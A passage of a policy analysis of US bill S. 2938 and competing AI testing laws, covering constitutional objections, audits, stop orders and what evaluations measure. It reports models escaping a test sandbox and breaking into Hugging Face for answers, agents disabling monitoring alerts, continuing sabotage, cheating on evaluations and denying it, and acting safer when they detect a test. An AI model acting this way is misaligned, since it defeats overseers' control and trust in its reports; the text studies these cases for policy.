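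The bill covers a developer only if its advanced system is "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and courts often read such words more narrowly than "affecting commerce". A company that sells no advanced system, such as a laboratory that uses its best model only to speed up its own research, could therefore argue that the bill does not apply to it.

Before deploying a system, developers would have to disclose only the information about it that the Secretary requested, which could be none. MIRI's assessment therefore overstates the requirement when it credits the bill with making them disclose "essentially all information." The Secretary's discretion alarms Ball, but it could also disappoint the bill's supporters if the Secretary requested too little.

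### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI (2026) said it was running a benchmark of hacking ability with the usual safeguards reduced. The models were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they found a way out and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. On OpenAI's first account, they broke in to get those answers.

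The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June about agents moving through OpenAI's network, and that staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.

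SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) noted that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that the prototype was the main driver of the incident and was "comparable in scale" to Sol.

Even if S. 2938 had been in force and the program running, it is unclear whether the bill would have covered either model, because OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train them. If both were below 10^26 operations, the bill would have required nothing. If Sol was above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to join the program before giving its first partners access on 26 June. Evaluators might then have tested Sol, and officials might have learned before the break-in how good it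 was at hacking.

The bill would have done much less about the prototype. OpenAI had no plans to deploy it, so the release ban would not have applied, and OpenAI would not have had to disclose it unless the Secretary asked. The company could have run the same evaluation on the same network with the same safeguards reduced. The program would have developed containment protocols, but only as recommendations. The bill also does not require developers to report incidents, so OpenAI could have handled the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, as it did, without telling the government. The escape would not have counted as deployment either, because the bill defines deployment as an action by the developer.

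The sponsors have nonetheless used such incidents to argue for their bill. In the September 2026 letter that Solender obtained, they wrote that swarms of rogue agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The incident is good evidence for that conclusion, but to deal with a case like this, the bill would need a duty covering internal use and probably a deadline for reporting incidents.

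The bill would have been more useful after the break-in. Scripps News reported that Hawley opened an investigation and wrote to OpenAI for details, and that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Under S. 2938, the Secretary could have demanded the underlying materials, at least for Sol, and OpenAI would have faced fines if it refused.

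### Trade secrets and the security of weights

The power to demand weights and training data would probably be challenged in court. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets because model weights, which a mathematical process produces, lack the human author that copyright requires, and because patents suit only some kinds of AI innovation. A trade secret, unlike a patent, is worthless as property once the public knows it.

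The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as such property. To register a pesticide, companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data about it. As Musser recounts, the Court held that where the statute had promised secrecy, the agency could not use one company's data to approve a competitor's product without paying for the data.

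A court hearing such a claim first asks whether a rule destroys all the economic value of the property. If it doesn't, the court weighs the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Musser found only one statute that a court had struck down entirely for taking trade secrets, a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas.

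xAI has already tried this argument against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief argued for greater public transparency. The federal government could not defend S. 2938 in the same way, since a full set of weights is nothing like a general summary.

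A better defense of the Act would be that developers would disclose information to an agency, not to the public. If the regulator keeps a trade secret confidential, competitors still can't use it, so it retains most of its value. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, suggests that disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest behind laws like California's in a more controlled way.

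The government could also rely on *Monsanto* itself, where the U.S. Supreme Court said that a company suffers no taking if it knows the conditions and voluntarily submits data in exchange for the advantages of registration, provided that the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Submitting data in return for permission to sell an AI model could be a similar exchange. But Musser notes that some scholars think the government may not make companies give up property rights to get a license. The defense is also weaker for models trained before the law existed, because their developers invested without knowing the condition. Hattingh sees the same weakness in the part of California's law that reaches back to 2022.

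Even if developers won a takings claim, the program might continue and they might only receive compensation, which is the usual remedy for a federal taking. Musser recommends that legislators provide a procedure for such claims, such as the arbitration the Court accepted in *Monsanto*, so that courts are less likely to strike down an entire statute. S. 2938 has no such procedure.

The bill has no confidentiality rule either. Coyle warns that nothing in it would stop the Department from sharing what it collects, on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA does let agencies withhold trade secrets and classified information, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. But the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that the Trade Secrets Act does not guarantee confidentiality to companies that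 submit data.

Not promising secrecy could help the government in court, since a company that was never promised secrecy has less reason to expect it. Musser suggests that legislators might decline to make the promise for this reason, so that an agency can publish information later if the public needs it. That is sensible for a summary of safety tests but not for weights, which Congress has no evident reason to publish. The government would lose very little by promising to keep weights secret, and doing so would answer one of the developers' best objections.

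Theft is probably a greater danger than deliberate disclosure. The bill doesn't limit how many copies of a model the Department may keep, restrict who can open them, or require it to delete them after testing. If a foreign intelligence service stole a copy, a rival government would have the model and the developer's secrets, perhaps before any American customer had used it. The sponsors could reply that federal agencies already have to secure their computer systems, that the testing would be classified, and that the Department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. Still, a department that held the weights of every leading American model would be an unusually attractive target. The bill allows evaluators to avoid much of the risk by working at the developer's site and copying weights only when a test requires it, but it doesn't make them do so.

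### Review before a developer must comply

Developers could also object under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that required hotels to keep guest records and made it a crime to refuse to show them to any police officer who asked. The Court struck the ordinance down 5–4 because, as Little explains in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, it gave hotels no "opportunity for precompliance review". A hotel must be able to take its objection to a neutral decision maker before it faces punishment.

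S. 2938 has a similar weakness. The daily fine can start as soon as a developer refuses a request, and the bill doesn't mention review. Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) lists four closely regulated industries that fall outside the rule: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards. AI development would be hard to add because it has almost no history of close regulation and because, on Little's reading, the Court seemed to be narrowing the exception.

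The sponsors could fix this without weakening the program much. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggested that Los Angeles might need only something like a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can challenge. The Department could make its requests in that form, and a court might read such a step into the bill to save it. A written request also gives a company more time to object than a hotel clerk has when a police officer is at the desk. But a developer that challenged a request for 60 days and lost could owe $60 million, so few would contest even a doubtful one. Congress would have to suspend the fine while a judge considered the objection.

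## How other testing laws and bills differ

S. 2938 requires developers to take part in a testing program. Congress could instead give testers a set number of days with each model, make developers hire outside auditors, let an official order a dangerous model off the market, or forbid a model's release until an agency approves it. Some of the texts below combine two of these approaches.

### Access for a fixed period

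Under a participation rule like S. 2938's, a developer may release its model as long as it has joined the program and answered requests. A fixed-access rule instead requires the developer to hand over the model a set number of days before release, and allows the release once those days have passed. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote two fixed-access bills in 2026.

He introduced S. 5061 on 21 July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before the model goes on the market. The NSA would also run a secure test-bed where critical infrastructure operators and their software suppliers could try the model against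 their own systems before its public release.

For Larch, the imagined company whose model is good at finding flaws in banking software, this means banks could learn which of their systems the model can break into and start patching them. That is useful even though the NSA's advice to the developer is expressly voluntary, and Larch could ignore all of it and launch on day 22.

S. 5061 defines a frontier model by its capabilities, covering any model that performs very well, or "could be modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. It could therefore cover Kimi K3 or a small distilled model, which S. 2938 probably misses. Coverage would be as uncertain as any capability test. A board of officials and outside experts would decide how to measure performance, but the bill doesn't delay the duty to give access,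 so that duty might begin before the board had finished.

If a company released a model without first giving the NSA access, the Attorney General would have to allow it seven days to withdraw the model and provide that access before bringing a case. Withdrawal would come too late if the model's weights were already public.

Warner's September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, lengthens the access period to 45 days. It would also create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require incident reports within 30 days or, in some cases, 72 hours. None of these provisions is a power to refuse release. A Republican objection blocked the bill, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*, reported. (Warner's SAFE AI Act also has NIST lead testing of models, but Senator Warner's office (2026)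 presented it as a response to AI-generated sexual abuse images.)

Nobody seems to agree on how much time evaluators need, as the competing proposals for the June executive order showed. The review period expires even if evaluators are too busy to examine the model.

### Independent audits

An audit rule requires the developer to hire an outside organization to examine it, and the government reads the reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main example, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

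The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as S. 2938, 10^26 operations, but reserves its heavier duties for large companies. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay an auditor to check every year whether it followed the plan. If its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its AI spending reaches $10 billion, it must also hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier judges whether the plan itself is adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

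Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new capabilities undermine an earlier finding. The developer would have to publish its own risk assessments by the time it deploys a model. But the bill does not have government staff test a model before release, or require a verifier to finish examining it by then. Companies would also have a year to comply after the Under Secretary licensed the first organization able to do the verification.

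The developer chooses and pays its examiner, which could create a conflict of interest. The bill bars annual auditors from having a financial interest in the company or accepting payment that depends on the result, and the Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's license if models it passed turn out to be unsafe. But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless one could lose its license but would rarely have to pay damages. A private verifier may also lack the classified knowledge that government testers have.

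The bill regulates what happens inside a company more strictly than S. 2938 does. Verifiers must consider risks from models that the developer uses only internally, and larger developers must send the Under Secretary a summary of those risks, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened.

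If this had been law in July 2026, and OpenAI's models had been above the threshold, the company would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by about 22 July, three days after it detected suspicious activity. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so the deadline would have added little. But the internal alert of 27 June may already have given OpenAI "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had lost control of its agents. If so, the government would have heard about the problem before the break-in.

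The text also settles several points that S. 2938 leaves open. Operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the compute threshold along with those of the original training run. A company is covered once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. Lending a model to an outside laboratory for evaluation does not count as deployment. However, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a more efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would stay outside the law.

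Trahan was rewriting the bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version expands incident reporting and adds audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### Emergency stop orders

Under a stop-order rule, release is lawful until an official finds a danger serious enough to halt it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue such an order when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as sales.

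Suppose Larch's verifier concludes that the model is about to enable attacks on payment systems that would cost billions. The verifier must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as Larch receives it. Larch would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. Larch has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order expires. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

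Courts can't review the order until it is final, except on constitutional claims. Larch could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. This is harsh, though less so than S. 2938, which provides no hearing. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order under the House bill also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model.

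The bill would also restrain the government by making Section 8 the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Five Democratic senators complained in August that the administration's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a statutory framework, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The exclusivity clause would address part of that complaint, but an administration could say it was restricting a model to keep American technology from China and argue that the clause didn't apply.

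The stop order's weak point is evidence, because a Secretary with no testers of their own would have to rely on verifiers' reports, incident reports and whatever other agencies happened to know. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the government would step in even later. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. That might limit the damage from Larch's model, but it wouldn't prevent the first attack.

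### Approval before release

In an approval regime, a company needs a government agency's permission before it can put a product on the market. American drug law is a familiar example. Under section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines unless an approved application is in effect, so a slow review by the agency keeps the drug off the market.

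The closest current AI proposal is a bill that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been negotiating but whose text they have not released. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks, describes a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

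A power to block differs from a requirement of approval when the government does nothing. If officials have neither approved Larch nor objected to it, it may launch under a blocking power but not under an approval rule. A backlog would therefore hold up models only under an approval rule. The reported terms don't settle which the senators intend, and the extent of the power was still under discussion in September.

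The negotiators also disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test and verify models. Cruz described the talks as being about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, so a hacking model like Larch's might not be covered. Warner, who was reviewing the draft, said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that much of it concerned disclosure after an incident. This seems inconsistent with a bill built around blocking releases, unless the draft does both or had changed by the time he saw it.

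Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a different framework in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for independent audits to verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a model. If developers could not release a model until it passed the audit, the auditor would in effect be approving releases.

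The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes beyond requiring approval. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the capacity to enter secured systems without authorization. If meeting that criterion alone were enough, Larch's hacking model might count as superintelligent even though its abilities are narrow.

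### The European Union and the states

The EU's AI Act already lets public officials examine frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of S. 2938's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, which often means before release. The developer must also run its own tests on the model, including trying to make it misbehave.

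The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The office can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a developer that refuses a request can be fined.

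The EU can test AI models under its power to investigate. Developers do not have to wait for an evaluation before launching a model, and most models may never get one.

The American states have done less. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. It does not require government testing. Neither does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's law appears to be similar. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office mentioned transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, but not government tests, when it explained why a June draft of the federal bill would take over all three states'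 frontier laws. The state laws' sponsors seem to think what they passed is limited. In September they asked AI companies to agree among themselves to slow development, with independent verification (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

The FRONTIER Act could stop states from going further. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill would override state laws on fewer subjects (transparency, outside audits and incident reporting), but with no end date. States could not require a developer to hand over a model or its weights for outside evaluation, or to get approval before release. If Congress passed only the July bill, federal law would not require government testing, and states probably could not require it either, except for systems they buy themselves. Trahan's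 November version would reportedly override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a state could add its own testing mandate.

### One model under each text

Suppose Larch trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, is rich enough to need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act, and sells in Europe and in all three states. The model can break into banks' payment systems, and Larch wants to launch it in two months.

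| Text | Who outside Larch examines the model | When | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department evaluators | No fixed time; possibly after launch | Nobody, if Larch takes part and answers requests |
| S. 5061 (Warner, July) | The NSA; infrastructure operators through the test-bed | From at least 21 days before launch | Nobody, once Larch has given 21 days' access |
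| Warner's September bill | Federal reviewers | From 45 days before launch | No power to refuse release among its main provisions |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A licensed private verifier | At least every six months, not tied to launch | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | Disputed; Klobuchar wants government experts | Not known | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
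| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints, if it opens an evaluation | Usually after launch | European Commission, by requiring restriction or withdrawal |
| California, New York and probably Illinois laws | No government tester | Not applicable | No state agency |

The American bills that guarantee the government an early look at AI systems don't let it act on what it finds. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act without examining a system first. The Senate draft might provide both early access and the power to act on the findings, if its drafters can agree on who does the testing.

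Congress could get much the same result by passing S. 5061 and the FRONTIER Act together. If NSA testers found on day 10 that Larch's model could empty accounts at several large banks, S. 5061 alone would let them warn the banks and advise Larch. With the FRONTIER Act also in force, they could take the finding to the Commerce Secretary, who would have 11 days to issue a provisional order before the launch. The Secretary would have difficulty meeting the legal standard, which requires concluding that a catastrophe is imminent, because a test shows only that a model is capable of an attack.

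## What the tests would look for and how the results would be used

A bad result would not block a release under S. 2938, so the tests matter only if someone acts on the results. Section 5(b) gives the Energy Department's program eight tasks. Five cover testing and advice based on it, and three prepare for future regulation.

### The tests and the advice to developers

The program must "offer standardized and classified testing and evaluation". In a standardized test, every model attempts the same tasks under the same conditions, so evaluators can compare models with one another and over time. Classifying the tests makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

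Standardized tests quickly become too easy for new AI models. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, found that the newest models completed nearly all the longest tasks in its standard set of hacking exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it limits how much text a model can use on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to reveal a trend. The limit keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. A program that reports to Congress for seven years would repeatedly have to choose between comparable results and a fuller measure of what models can do.

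Evaluators must also attack each model's safeguards with jailbreaks at least as good as those they expect in the real world. The U.S. Senate text calls for red teams, people who play the attacker, with "expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". CAISI already does similar work, such as testing whether an outsider can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found that the safeguards let the model help write exploits, though it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. That resistance gives limited protection because anyone who runs their own copy can get around the safeguards.

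The program must also, "to the extent feasible", arrange independent assessments and "blind model evaluations". The bill doesn't specify who should be blind. It could mean that evaluators don't know whose model they are testing, or that developers don't see the tasks in advance. The second kind is probably more useful, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 suggests. V4 looked roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. It did worse on several of the benchmarks that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results, including a software engineering test that CAISI had held back. Overall, CAISI found that V4 trailed the leading American models by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

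After testing, the program would give the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures. It would also recommend containment methods and emergency plans. The program would need to contain models during its own tests too. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents that AISI was testing tried to attack real people and organizations over the internet. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. The attacks failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to approximate what a capable human attacker could do. The program's tests would need to be just as realistic, but S. 2938 sets no safety rules for them.

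### What counts as an adverse AI incident

The tests would collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". The bill's definition of such an incident covers loss-of-control scenarios, a risk of weaponization by an adversary of the United States, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt to bring about any of these also counts.

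A loss-of-control scenario occurs when a system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operates beyond the scope that they intended
- pursues goals that they did not intend
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

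Suppose a bank asks Larch's model for a 100-word summary and the model writes 120 words. The model has behaved contrary to its instructions, so on a literal reading of the bill this is a loss-of-control scenario and therefore an adverse AI incident. Larch would not owe a fine, because the bill doesn't penalize incidents. But every model makes such mistakes, so the likelihood of an incident would be close to 100 percent for all of them, and Congress would learn nothing from the figure.

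A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" makes harm to humanity a condition of every item on the list. That reading would exclude the long summary, but it would also exclude a case where a model quietly switched off its monitoring and hurt nobody, which is the kind of early warning evaluators want. It would be better for the Department to keep the broad list and grade each incident by severity, which the bill allows.

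The overlap between items is useful in hard cases. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it thought this included monitoring notifications. The agent arguably followed its instructions but still subverted oversight. According to OpenAI, the evaluators in AISI's July tests had not told the agents how they could use the internet. It is debatable whether the agents disobeyed an instruction, but they clearly went beyond the scope AISI intended.

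The bill defines scheming as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", including by hiding capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. An evaluator can see that a model's account of its work is false, but has to infer whether the model gave it in order to deceive. The definition doesn't seem to cover lying to a member of the public who neither designed nor operates the system.

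Evaluators could measure some of these things before release much better than others.

| What the bill covers | Can a test before release measure it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, including on infrastructure | Yes, for capability | The model can attack a simulated network |
| Other weaponization | Partly | Experts can check a model's advice but can't safely build the weapon |
| Breaking instructions or rules, or exceeding the intended scope | Yes | Evaluators can compare conduct with the rules, but must separate serious breaches from trivial ones |
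| Subverting oversight or shutdown | Partly | Evaluators can create an opportunity, but the model may recognize it as a test |
| Unintended goals and scheming | Weakly | Evaluators see conduct and have to infer its purpose |
| Erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets | No | The effects depend on how people use the system after release |

Even for the measurable items, testing provides only part of what is needed to estimate a likelihood. A test can measure how often Larch's model breaks into a simulated bank, but not how many criminals will try to use it against a real one.

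The Department would need surveys to study labor markets, a more sensible method than testing a model nobody has used yet. The June 2026 draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics add questions about AI use to their surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### What government tests found in 2026

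AISI's tests are the best public examples of what the program could produce. On 1 December, AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login credentials and had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research part of the network.

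Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the cyber range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

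AISI got these results with the models' safeguards switched off, on a network that had automated protection but no human defenders. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The results are therefore better evidence of a large jump from Sol to Astra than of what Astra would do to a well-defended company.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a second, outside evaluation that used a different set of challenges, supports that reading. It also found a clear improvement over Sol, and Astra discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. But Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones. Congress could be misled if it saw only one of these reports.

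CAISI and AISI together tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. One test gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never turned a flaw into full control of its target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

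The evaluators called the results preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Even so, officials learned that K3 was well behind the leading models but could still take over a small, weakly defended network, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. K3 probably falls below S. 2938's compute threshold, so the program would probably not have tested it.

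The timing of a test also matters, because evaluators who test a model early may underestimate the version that customers get. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the same 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. A later version completed it in six, and also solved a second range that the first version had failed to solve. S. 2938 doesn't specify whether a developer must submit the final version.

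Tests for loss of control are less settled. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Anthropic models as research agents inside an AI company, across 297 scenarios. None began sabotaging the research unprompted. AISI then gave them work that an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. The second test is less realistic, but a model might inherit another model's work in a company that uses several models.

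Breaches of a test's rules are easier to count. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers attempts to solve hacking tasks by forbidden means, such as searching for the answer online or attacking the evaluation software. Every model tested made such attempts, from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked about the attempts, the models' answers often didn't acknowledge them. This conduct fits the bill's definition of loss of control, and can invalidate a capability test by making a model look more skilled than it is.

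A developer's tests and a government's can suggest opposite conclusions about the same model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be right, because they concern different situations. A government that relied on OpenAI's figure would have missed the supply-chain attacks.

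### Models that recognize a test

A test is informative only if the model would behave similarly in real use, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In AISI's sabotage study, every model could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when AISI asked it to.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings it meets during a long task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, according to Infobae.

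A model's belief about the purpose of a test seemed to matter more than whether it recognized that it was being tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. The model succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test concerned warnings, but in only 22.8 percent where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers, who work for OpenAI, caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

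Tests can also err in the more worrying direction, by making a model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The added line hardly changed the behavior of the older Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

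Tests may make a model look either better or worse than it is, so the program couldn't correct its results by a fixed amount. It could compare its test results with records of real use. The Secretary's power to request materials might cover such records for a model already on sale, though developers would object on the grounds of customer privacy. For a model that nobody outside the company has used, the Department could at best ask for records of internal use.

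### The plan for Congress

Setting up the program could take 90 of the 360 days the Secretary has to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. That would leave 270 days to test models and write the plan.

The plan must summarize what the tests found, including on scheming, self-replication and the automation of AI development. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how such a summary might look. It reports, for example, that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time in 2025, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023. Legislators can follow a trend like that without seeing secret test questions.

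The plan must also recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. It must outline "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services. Such monitoring could help verify whether a company's training run passes the compute threshold, but it would extend oversight to chip owners and cloud companies that build no models. The plan must also suggest any changes in resources that permanent oversight would need, such as more money, a new office in an existing agency or a new agency.

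The Secretary must update the plan at least once a year until the program ends. The seven-year sunset applies only to the program, so the release ban would stay in place. If Congress didn't renew the program, developers would have no program to join, as in the months before it opened. The sponsors could prevent this by making developers' duties expire on the same day as the program.

### Superintelligence and nationalization

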